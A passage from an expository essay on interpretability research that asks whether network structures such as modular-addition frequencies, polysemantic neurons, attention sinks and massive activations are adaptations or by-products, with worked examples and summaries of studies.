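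But the run with tiny steps ended at exactly that solution. "Gradient descent prefers small weights" is true of this network if it starts near zero, but not if it starts at (2, 0). We could rescue the claim by saying that the second run minimises a different quantity, such as the distance of w₁² − w₂² from 4. But we can write some objective for any outcome once we have seen it, so an extra objective needs the same independent justification that Orzack and Sober demand of an extra constraint.

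The best worked-out candidate for modular addition is the margin. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) defined it as the smallest gap, across all the data, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, with the total size of the weights held fixed. They proved that if a network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, then in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other solutions fit all the data without these clean single-frequency waves, but their margins are smaller. Networks trained on addition modulo 71 came close to the predicted margin and had the predicted neurons.

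This is an impressive derivation, since the definition of the margin doesn't involve waves. But the objective partly reflects how the team chose to train the networks. They used an explicit penalty on the cube of each neuron's length, which the proof relies on, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the square. In this kind of network, a neuron's output grows with the cube of its length, so two copies of length 0.79 can replace one neuron of length 1 without changing the network's output. This replacement leaves the cubic penalty unchanged but raises the ordinary penalty by 26%, so ordinary weight decay favours fewer, larger neurons.

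A more standard network, with ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) and ordinary weight decay, came close to the prediction that each neuron uses a single frequency. About 90% of a typical neuron's strength was in one frequency. So the prediction extends somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof.

The second prediction does worse in the networks that people first wanted to explain. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks do use every frequency if each number arrives as a separate input. Adding a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and they say they don't know why. Perhaps the largest margin in those architectures needs only a few frequencies, but somebody would have to derive that. Training might also stop short of the largest margin. The theorem connecting weight decay to the margin applies to the lowest point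 of the penalised loss and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

Explanations based on small weights have a better record of producing new predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete under weight decay. Weight decay favours the circuit that needs less weight to produce the same output. Memorising takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while a general rule doesn't, so memorising should win when there are few enough examples. The account therefore predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a much smaller data set, and that networks would generalise only partly at intermediate sizes. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The extra objective here, weight decay, was part of the training from the start, so nobody had to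 infer it from the result.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins's argument from difficulty, which they made about brains and networks, suggests a different reply, that modular addition may be too easy. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second, and they acknowledge that the principle that follows is a tautology. Based on this principle, they recommend that researchers who want to learn how a brain or network must work study demanding, realistic tasks from the beginning, using networks only just large enough to succeed.

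The advice about size fits the evidence on modular addition, where networks with larger embeddings retain more frequencies. But the solutions in a smaller set can still differ greatly. In the two-layer linear networks, both solutions give the same output for every input, so no test of outputs alone, however hard, could distinguish them. Harder tests narrow down what a network computes, but they narrow down how it does so only to the extent that different methods would eventually give different answers.

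Cao and Yamins allow for this, since they expect systems that share a hard task to resemble each other only in functionally relevant ways. But it is hard to decide which ways are relevant. Two networks that draw the same skull are functionally identical until someone edits a weight or trains them on something else, so their internal differences matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to edit them.

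Language modelling is a hard task, so I expect it to rule out many mechanisms that work in toy networks. But language models also have a lot of spare capacity, which allows more mechanisms to reach the same loss.

### Guessing the weights instead of training them

An explanation that credits the optimizer assumes that gradient descent affects which solutions networks reach. Researchers can test this by drawing weights at random, keeping the networks that happen to fit the data, and checking which mechanisms they use. If the mix of mechanisms is the same as in trained networks, the architecture and the distribution of the random weights are enough to explain it.

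The two-weight network is small enough that we can calculate this. If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs whose product is very close to 1, the larger weight is at most twice the smaller in about 56% of them. Only about 9% are at least as lopsided as (2.06, 0.49). Guessing therefore favours even splits without any gradient descent, because very large weights are rarely drawn.

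The preference depends on the distribution we draw guesses from. If the first weight's distribution is four times as wide and the second's a quarter as wide, the typical split becomes 4 and 0.25. Guess-and-check therefore removes the optimizer from the explanation, but we still have to justify our choice of distribution, just as we would have to justify a penalty.

The method also quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. With p = 59 there are 3,481 sums, and the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 59³⁴⁸¹ if each answer is equally likely. For problems much larger than toy ones, researchers have to compare different optimizers instead.

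### Working out what the loss explains

The practical procedure is to train the network from many random seeds and attribute to the loss only what stays the same across runs. The number of seeds matters more than people tend to assume. If a structure appears in all 5 of 5 runs, its true frequency could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it appears in all of 20 runs, that lower bound rises to 86%, and with 100 runs it rises to 97%.

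The researcher should choose the level of description before comparing the runs. Networks trained from different seeds might all use circles but with different frequencies, and it's too easy to pick a level afterwards at which they match. The runs should also have the same loss, including any penalty, and not just the same accuracy. If one mechanism always has a slightly higher loss, that difference may explain why it is rare.

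A researcher can next vary the optimizer, the step size, the weight decay and the scale of the starting weights, preferably one at a time. If a structure disappears when the step size changes but the loss stays the same, the structure depends at least partly on the step size. Changing the architecture afterwards can reveal structures that depend on it, such as the disc in the network that adds its embeddings.

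Even a structure that passes all of these checks might come from something the runs still share. The remaining check is to keep the network and change the task. If circles appear when the network learns modular addition but not when it learns a table of random answers, the demands of addition help to explain them. If circles appear in both cases, the loss on addition explains much less.

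## Polysemantic neurons: useful compression or accident

Many neurons in image and language models respond to several unrelated things, such as poetry and dice. This seems to be usual in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

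One explanation for these polysemantic neurons is that sharing neurons lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, which lowers the loss. Another is that unrelated features land on the same neuron by chance and training never separates them. Researchers have modeled both explanations mathematically, so we can say fairly precisely where the two differ.

### Packing features into too few dimensions

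The compression explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze n features through m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then to recover all n. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden space. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ is the weight the researchers gave to feature i.

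Without the ReLU, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the number of features it keeps depends on how rare they are. A network with five features and two dimensions keeps only the two most important if all the features are usually active. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

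The smallest case has two features, one hidden dimension and no biases. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. When a feature is active, its value is uniform between 0 and 1. If the weights are +1 and −1, the hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is exactly right. If only the second is active, at 0.6, the outputs are 0 and 0.6. The network makes a mistake only when both are active. With values of 0.6 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. There are two errors of this size, and they occur with probability p², so the expected squared error is

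p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

A network that represents one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other has an expected error of p/3. At p = 0.1, this error is 0.033, compared with 0.0033 for sharing. Sharing has a tenth of the error because it fails only when both features appear together.

The ReLU is essential here. Shi, Li and colleagues work through a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1 in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026). The ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare, while no linear readout can account for more than half of the variation in either.

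### The phase change and the shapes

The same example shows why networks switch abruptly between dropping a feature and sharing. Suppose the second feature has importance I and the first has importance 1. The loss is then p²(1 + I)/6 for sharing, Ip/3 for dropping the second feature, and p/3 for dropping the first. At p = 0.1, sharing is the best of these three options when I is between 1/19 and 19. As I rises past 1/19, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained networks with many combinations of importance and sparsity, and they compared these boundaries to phase changes in physics.

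Their calculation for two features considered only these three options, but there is at least one more, which Shi and colleagues say Tom McGrath found in a comment published with the paper. If both weights are about 0.71, each output is half the sum of the two features. The loss is then p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the p²/3 from sharing with opposite signs when p is above 4/7. At p = 0.9, the two losses are 0.098 and 0.27. The hidden unit responds to both features, but the network can't separate them. So a unit can be polysemantic and give the lowest available loss even when the network hasn't stored two usable features.

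Larger networks arrange features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra as well as opposite pairs. In a triangle, three features share two dimensions at angles of 120°. Each feature lowers the readouts of the other two by half its own value, and the ReLU sets negative readouts to zero, so the network perfectly recovers any feature that appears alone. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the hidden activity is zero, the same as when none is active.

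A pentagon fits 2.5 features into each dimension, compared with 1.5 for a triangle and 2 for an opposite pair. But neighbouring directions are only 72° apart, so about 31% of each feature's value leaks into its neighbours with a positive sign. The ReLU can remove this only with a negative bias, which also shrinks the correct values.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model. The geometry does depend on features being independent. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which networks arranged correlated features in clusters and cycles instead.

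### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the hidden dimensions as a budget. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it uses:

Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an equal and opposite pair has a capacity of ½. The total capacity of all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

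If a little more capacity would help one feature more than another, moving capacity from the second to the first would lower the loss. So at the minimum, a little more capacity must lower the loss equally for every feature with a partial share. A feature that would still benefit more than these when its capacity is 1 gets a whole dimension, and one that would benefit less even at zero gets nothing.

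Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that squares its hidden values and must output a weighted sum of its squared inputs. The table applies their formulas to four features with two dimensions to share. Each feature is active one time in eleven. When active, it always has the same size and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Importance | Capacity | Marginal loss reduction |
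|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 32 |

In this model, the best network shares dimensions only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. For features like those in the table, kurtosis equals 1 divided by the probability of being active, so sharing helps only if they are active less than a third of the time. That threshold is specific to the squaring network, since in the two-feature ReLU example sharing was better until p reached 4/7.

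Scherlis and colleagues also trained small networks, including some with six features and three neurons, and the capacities broadly matched their calculations. Together with the phase diagrams, this is good evidence that training can produce superposition because it lowers the loss. This explains how much capacity each feature gets, but not why a feature shares capacity with one feature rather than another that would serve equally well.

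### When sharing is an accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there is room for every feature. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes a network much like Elhage and colleagues' but with at least as many hidden neurons as features. Two other important differences are that training penalizes the total size of the hidden activity, which is called L1 regularization, and that only one feature is active at a time.

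The process has four steps:

1. At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron, and one of those weights happens to be the largest.
2. The reconstruction loss increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. If the proportional growth is 10% per step and the penalty takes off 0.01, a weight of 0.12 grows by 0.002 and a weight of 0.08 shrinks by 0.002.
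3. As the network gets better at reconstructing the feature, the proportional growth slows down. Larger and larger weights start to shrink, until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one with the head start.
4. Two features may end up with the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each one sets off the other's output, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay.

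100 features form 4,950 pairs. With 1,000 neurons, each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance that both features start out most strongly associated with the same neuron, which makes about 5 colliding pairs. About half of these should have opposite signs, which leaves 2 or 3 polysemantic neurons.

The report estimates that a network with n features and m neurons will have n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. It tests this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, a range over which the predicted number falls from 64 to 4. The measured numbers followed the predicted trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. Adding neurons therefore reduces this kind of polysemanticity slowly, and eliminating it takes roughly n² neurons.

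Each feature's weight grew because it lowered the loss, but sharing neurons between features did not lower the loss. A network with a separate neuron for every feature would do just as well. In Sober's terms, there was selection for representing each feature, but only selection of the sharing.

In both Elhage and colleagues' smallest compression example and Lecomte and colleagues' network, one neuron has a weight of +1 for one feature and −1 for another. The features share a neuron in the first network because no other is available, but in the second, hundreds of neurons may be idle. Someone who examined only those two weights could not tell whether the features had to share.

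A commenter on the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together. If they sometimes do, sharing a neuron carries a penalty (p²/3 in the earlier example) that separate neurons would avoid, so the commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. Lecomte's team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that somebody should test it.

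Even if sharing a neuron slightly raises the loss, training might not separate the features. The network uses the same weights to write to a neuron and to read from it, so if all of an idle neuron's weights are exactly zero, their gradients are zero too, and gradient descent cannot start moving a feature there. The sharing would then be a harmful by-product that persists even though the network has the weights needed to remove it. Real networks use separate weights for reading and writing, and few of these are exactly zero, so this problem may be less common in them.

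### Noise and rotation

Polysemantic neurons can also lower the loss without saving any space. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue that mixing features protects a network against noise such as the random loss of neurons in dropout. Suppose a network stores two numbers, x and y, in three neurons with activities x, y and x + y. It can lose any one neuron and still recover both numbers. The third neuron is polysemantic even though the network has more neurons than features.

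Marshall and Kirchner calculate that after N layers with a dropout rate of D, a code with no redundancy keeps a fraction (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity, while a redundant code can keep 1 − D. With 10% dropout and ten layers, these fractions are 35% and 90%. When they trained image networks with more dropout, the networks' activity generally became more redundant. This explanation is also adaptive, but it applies only if training includes some kind of noise.

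Neurons can look polysemantic even when features don't interfere. If two features point in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, and rotating the axes by 45° gives each feature its own axis.

Only some parts of a network encourage features to align with individual neurons. A ReLU does, because it acts on each neuron separately. But rotating a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which its layers add their results, doesn't change the output if the surrounding weights are rotated to match. Nothing except possibly the optimizer therefore encourages features there to align with individual coordinates.

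Sometimes the researcher has chosen the wrong features. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers. It can do so using the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

The network's neurons then respond to x + y or x − y. They look polysemantic to someone who expects one neuron for x and another for y, but the calculation requires exactly these responses.

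### How to separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different expectations when researchers change the network:

| Test | Compression | Accident | Protection from noise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer, with the number of features fixed | Sharing ends once every feature has room | Sharing falls in proportion to 1/width | Sharing continues | Sharing continues |
| Train from new seeds | Rare and less important features share in most runs | Different pairs share in each run | The amount of redundancy stays similar | The mixtures change, but a rotation can undo them |
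| Remove the L1 penalty or the noise | Sharing continues | Nothing forces each feature onto a single neuron | Redundancy falls when the noise goes | Removing L1 makes alignment less likely |
| Count recoverable features | More than the dimensions | No more than the dimensions | Usually fewer than the dimensions | No more than the dimensions |
| Separate the features at the same width | Loss rises | Loss stays the same or falls | Loss rises when there is noise | Loss stays the same |

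Forced separation is the most informative of these tests because it directly measures whether the network benefits from sharing. In one example, two features share a neuron at p = 0.1, with an error of 0.0033. If no other neuron is available, separating them means dropping one, and the error rises to 0.033. If another neuron is idle, one feature can move there and the error falls to zero.

*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training for a few more steps. The copies might then take one feature each. But duplication also adds a neuron, which would help a network that was short of space. A better version would also delete an idle neuron to keep the total the same.

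The width test is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many features a real network could use. In Elhage and colleagues' model, doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns, as long as many more remain unlearned. A language model could therefore have as many features per neuron at twice the width, so finding that its neurons are still polysemantic would not be evidence that polysemanticity is an accident.

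Removing the L1 penalty from Lecomte and colleagues' network could increase the number of polysemantic neurons, even though collisions would no longer be permanent. The penalty favors solutions that align features with individual neurons. Without it, the solutions can be rotated freely, and nearly every neuron may respond to nearly every feature.

### A lower loss than expected

Experiments on a small computing task show how easily researchers can credit a lower loss to the wrong cause. Shi and colleagues' survey describes a network with 50 hidden neurons that Dan Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. It reached a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

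Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation for the network's advantage. The original set-up passed the features through a fixed random embedding, which mixed some of each feature into the targets for the others. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network already trained with the mixing. Their curves come from single runs, so the details are uncertain, but the advantage seems to have come from predicting the mixing.

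Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without the mixing. Under squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, the network shared its neurons across all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

A fourth-power loss favors spreading errors over all the features much more strongly than a squared loss does. One error of 1 and two errors of 0.7 give nearly equal squared losses, 1 and 0.98, but their fourth-power losses are 1 and 0.48. A shortage of neurons alone did not produce sharing here, so an explanation of shared neurons as compression has to specify the loss and the task.

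### Evidence from language models

The clearest case for superposition in a language model is at the output. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so if each token counts as a feature, the directions for different tokens have to overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, argued that the average squared overlap should fall as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and that part of the loss should fall with it. In openly available language models, they estimated that this part of the loss falls with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Doubling the width would therefore divide it by about 1.9 instead of 2.

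The match is fairly close, but other mechanisms might produce a similar curve. Liu and colleagues also examined just the output layer, and Shi and colleagues point out that the intermediate layers have not been measured. Most discussion of polysemantic neurons concerns those layers.

Evidence about the neurons themselves is weaker. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class of text in several data sets. The selections for favourable and unfavourable film reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons, compared with about 30% expected by chance. However, this measure would also count a neuron as polysemantic if it were very active on all English text.

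A neuron may also respond to two meanings because they share a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier studies of superposition did not check for this. A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank" might only detect the word "bank", and then there is no need to explain why training combined the two meanings in one neuron.

If features collide by chance, the collisions should differ from model to model, because each model starts from different random weights. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for pairs of features unrelated in meaning that interfered with each other in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They found shared patterns, used them to design interventions, and reported that the effects carried over to models with other architectures and training. They concluded that superposition in language models is "NOT random".

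This counts against the idea that random starting weights decide every pairing, but it doesn't show that the pairings lower the loss. The models learned from similar kinds of text, so both could have paired features that rarely occur together or that have some hidden correlation. Gong and colleagues also identified the features with sparse autoencoders, which may have contributed some of the common structure.

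Sparse autoencoders can't settle the number of features either. Researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has, so finding more latents than dimensions doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. Heap and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied trained autoencoders to random networks.

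Kong and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing forced separation. According to the survey, they split each neuron into several with fewer connections and kept the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On logic tasks this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when there were many features per neuron, and it also helped several kinds of image classifier. Sharing neurons among features evidently hurt performance in those networks. But the split networks had more neurons, so the improvement could mean either that the originals had too few neurons for their features or that some features shared neurons by accident.

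Superposition may also have harmful by-products. When features overlap, an attacker can make many tiny changes to an input that all push the same output in the same direction. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes and found that the most effective attacks exploited these overlaps. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the feature directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The vulnerability does not lower the training loss itself, but it comes from a structure that does.

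Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much compression, rotation and redundancy each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of it, but acknowledges having no demonstration of the alternatives in real models. That is a reasonable guess, since language models have far more potential features than neurons and most of those features are rare. But to show that a particular neuron is polysemantic because sharing lowers the loss, researchers still need to test what happens when its features are separated.

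## By-products of architecture and optimizer: attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks and massive activations are easier to explain than polysemantic neurons, because researchers have found changes to a network's design that stop one or both from forming. Nobody can easily train a language model without polysemantic neurons, which is partly why it is hard to say what they do for the model.

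An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a marker that opens every text and has no content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of the attention heads in Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks on the first token.

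A massive activation, or spike, is an activation hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. Spikes occur in a few channels (single coordinates of the residual stream) at a few tokens, often the same tokens that act as sinks. They make it harder to store activations in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values, and if these are spaced evenly from −1,500 to 1,500 to cover the spikes, they are 200 apart, so activations of 1 and 50 are stored as the same number.

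### From spike to sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how spikes lead to sinks in the Llama and Qwen families of models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers treat it the same way whatever text follows. They turn its vector towards one particular direction.
2. An early feed-forward block amplifies that direction. The output grows roughly with the square of the input's component in that direction, so doubling the component quadruples the output. A few channels reach values in the thousands.
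3. Later blocks only add to the residual stream, so the spike stays there until a block near the end adds an equally large value with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the 4th adds the spike and the 62nd removes it.
4. Before each attention block, normalization scales the token's vector to a fixed length. The spike makes up nearly all of that length, so the other channels shrink to almost nothing.
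5. The token therefore gives a head nearly the same key in every text, and the head can learn queries that match this key by default.

The fourth step is easy to check with four channels and a fixed length of 2. The vectors (1000, 500, 1, −2) and (1000, 500, −3, 2) become (1.789, 0.894, 0.002, −0.004) and (1.789, 0.894, −0.005, 0.004), which are almost identical even though they come from different tokens. Doubling the two large values would barely change the result, so once a spike dominates its token, making it bigger has little further effect on what the next block receives.

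The first token's meaning hardly affects whether it produces a spike. In each of seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced one when Sun and colleagues put the token first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce spikes later in the sequence, because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

Attending to the sink adds little to a head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short key and value vectors. A short key can still receive a lot of attention if it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. For example, if the sink gets 90% of the attention and its value has length 0.1, while the other tokens' values have length 1, the head's output has length at most 0.19. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token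 is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token and does almost nothing.

### Why heads might need a sink

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop a network from mixing its tokens too much. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each layer gives each token 90% of its own value plus 10% of the other's. After 30 layers, the difference between them is about 0.001. If the heads send most of their attention to a sink, so that each layer mixes in only 1% of the other token's value, the difference after 30 layers is about 0.55.

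To test whether the sink limits mixing between tokens in Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens' representations. The change spread much further when they removed the first token. This is good evidence that the sink limits mixing in Gemma now, although removing a token that the model relies on may also disrupt it in other ways. The result does not show that sinks formed because they limit mixing.

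Their introduction makes a weaker argument, that because sinks are widespread and nobody designed them, "they must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of inference. Sinks would be just as widespread if they were a by-product of the architecture.

A second explanation starts from the fact that a head's softmax attention weights must add up to one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that this constraint makes a sink unavoidable in a particular task. Each sequence has at least four tokens and starts with a marker that has no content. Every other token has content drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and one of them, at a random position, is the trigger. Separate coordinates identify the marker, the trigger and the ordinary tokens. At the trigger, the network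 must output the average of all the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

Without a sink, a head has difficulty outputting zero. If two ordinary tokens contain 3 and 5, for example, any weighted average of them lies between 3 and 5. The head could multiply all content by zero, but that would also erase the content it needs at the trigger. The only remaining option is to attend to the marker.

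For one-layer networks, Ran-Milo proves that as the worst error approaches zero, attention to the marker approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to 1 as you like. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. It covers attention-only networks, without feed-forward blocks or gates. Ran-Milo also shows that ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no attention on the marker.

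In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) propose that training can concentrate attention on one token even when the task doesn't require it. For example, a head that must output 6 has the same loss whether it averages two values of 6 or puts all its weight on one of them. The attention weights start equal, but one value is slightly more useful by chance, so its weight rises. The gradient on each value is proportional to its weight, so that value improves faster than the other, and its weight rises again.

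For one common loss, the attention weight on a single token provably approaches 1, an example of implicit bias. But the proof is for a model whose scores and values are trained directly, in infinitely small steps, whereas a transformer calculates both from parameters shared by all tokens. The proof also does not explain why language models so often concentrate attention on the first token.

Both proofs lead us to expect fewer sinks without softmax, and experiments in both papers found this. To tell the two explanations apart, we need an experiment that keeps softmax but gives heads another way to output nothing.

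### Retraining with a different design

Sun and colleagues ran such an experiment as part of a larger series. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one aspect of the architecture or training at a time. For each model, they measured the largest activation, the perplexity (e raised to the loss in nats, so lower is better), and the sink ratio, which is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold.

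| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, with only queries and keys normalized on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each channel, set by the current representation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
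| Gate on each channel, the same for all inputs | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The baseline normalizes the input to each block. Sandwich normalization also normalizes the output, which prevents any block from adding thousands to a channel. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel no longer shrinks the rest. These changes cut the largest activation by 86% to 98%, but the sink ratio stayed about the same or rose, so sinks can evidently form without spikes. The last row of the table shows the opposite, with spikes ten times as large but far fewer sinks.

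Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number calculated from the current representation, so a head can contribute nothing without a sink. This almost eliminated sinks, even though the model still used softmax. With a gate that stayed the same for every input, the sink ratio was 42.2%, so the additional weights were not responsible for the reduction. A single gate shared by all the heads was also less effective, with a sink ratio of 31.2%.

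This is fairly good evidence that sinks in ordinary models are adaptations, because training produces them when heads have no other way to switch off for particular inputs, and mostly doesn't when a gate can switch the heads off. It also counts against the idea that training with softmax automatically produces sinks on the first token. Attention in the gated models might still concentrate on other tokens, as Varre and colleagues' account would suggest.

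The results fit the over-mixing explanation less well. Barbero and colleagues predicted that larger models and longer training contexts would produce stronger sinks, and report confirming this in Llama 3.1 models and their own training runs. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, the sink ratio stayed between 42% and 46% at maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. It fell to 13% when the loss ignored the early positions, although the network still had to process long texts, where mixing should do the most harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when predicting from nearby words. Limiting over-mixing may be another benefit, but it probably isn't the main reason most sinks in these models formed.

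### Unnecessary but not idle

The model with sandwich normalization had much smaller spikes than the baseline and a slightly lower perplexity (9.8 versus 10.1, a difference in loss of about 0.03 nats). So a low loss doesn't require huge spikes, and we need to look at the design to explain why the baseline has them. Sun and colleagues call the overlap between spikes and sinks "a byproduct of the default normalization and training recipe".

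If a structure can be removed without harm, that supports the by-product explanation but doesn't prove it. Training might build spikes because they make sinks easier to form under the usual normalization, and form sinks another way when the normalization changes. The spikes would then be an adaptation with a good substitute. Gates set by the current representation shrank the spikes to about 200 without changing the normalization, which suggests that spikes grow partly because the network needs sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a similar result from 2024, in which massive activations did not form once attention had its own trainable bias parameters.

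However, the run with spikes of 38,470 had few sinks, so making sinks can't explain all of a spike's growth. The by-product explanation seems to work best for the part of a spike's size beyond what is needed to dominate the token. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell to 33.8% and perplexity worsened to 10.4.

Deleting the spikes from a finished model could still harm it, because its other weights may have adapted to them. McClendon and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410m by ablating its largest channels at an intermediate checkpoint. Ablating one of them reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but ablating the top three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. The spikes were helping to maintain the sink, and when one channel was ablated, others compensated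 for it.

Spikes may also help during training in a way that no measurement of the finished model would detect. McClendon and colleagues describe a 2026 theory by Chen and colleagues that spikes limit the gradients at the sink. A token that many later tokens attend to also receives gradients from all of them. Backpropagation through normalization divides these gradients by the token's overall size, so doubling the size halves the gradients. When Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients by another method, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained. If the theory is right, spikes help training even if the trained network's predictions don't need them.

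### The optimizer's contribution

The explanations so far leave open why the large values collect in single channels. In a vector with 4,096 channels, a value of 3,818 in one channel contributes the same length as a value of about 60 in every channel. Rotating the residual stream can leave the network's outputs unchanged, so there is no obvious reason for its values to favour individual coordinates. When they do, researchers say that the network has a privileged basis.

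In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer. Kurtosis was far higher than the value of about 3 expected if the activations had no special alignment with the channels.

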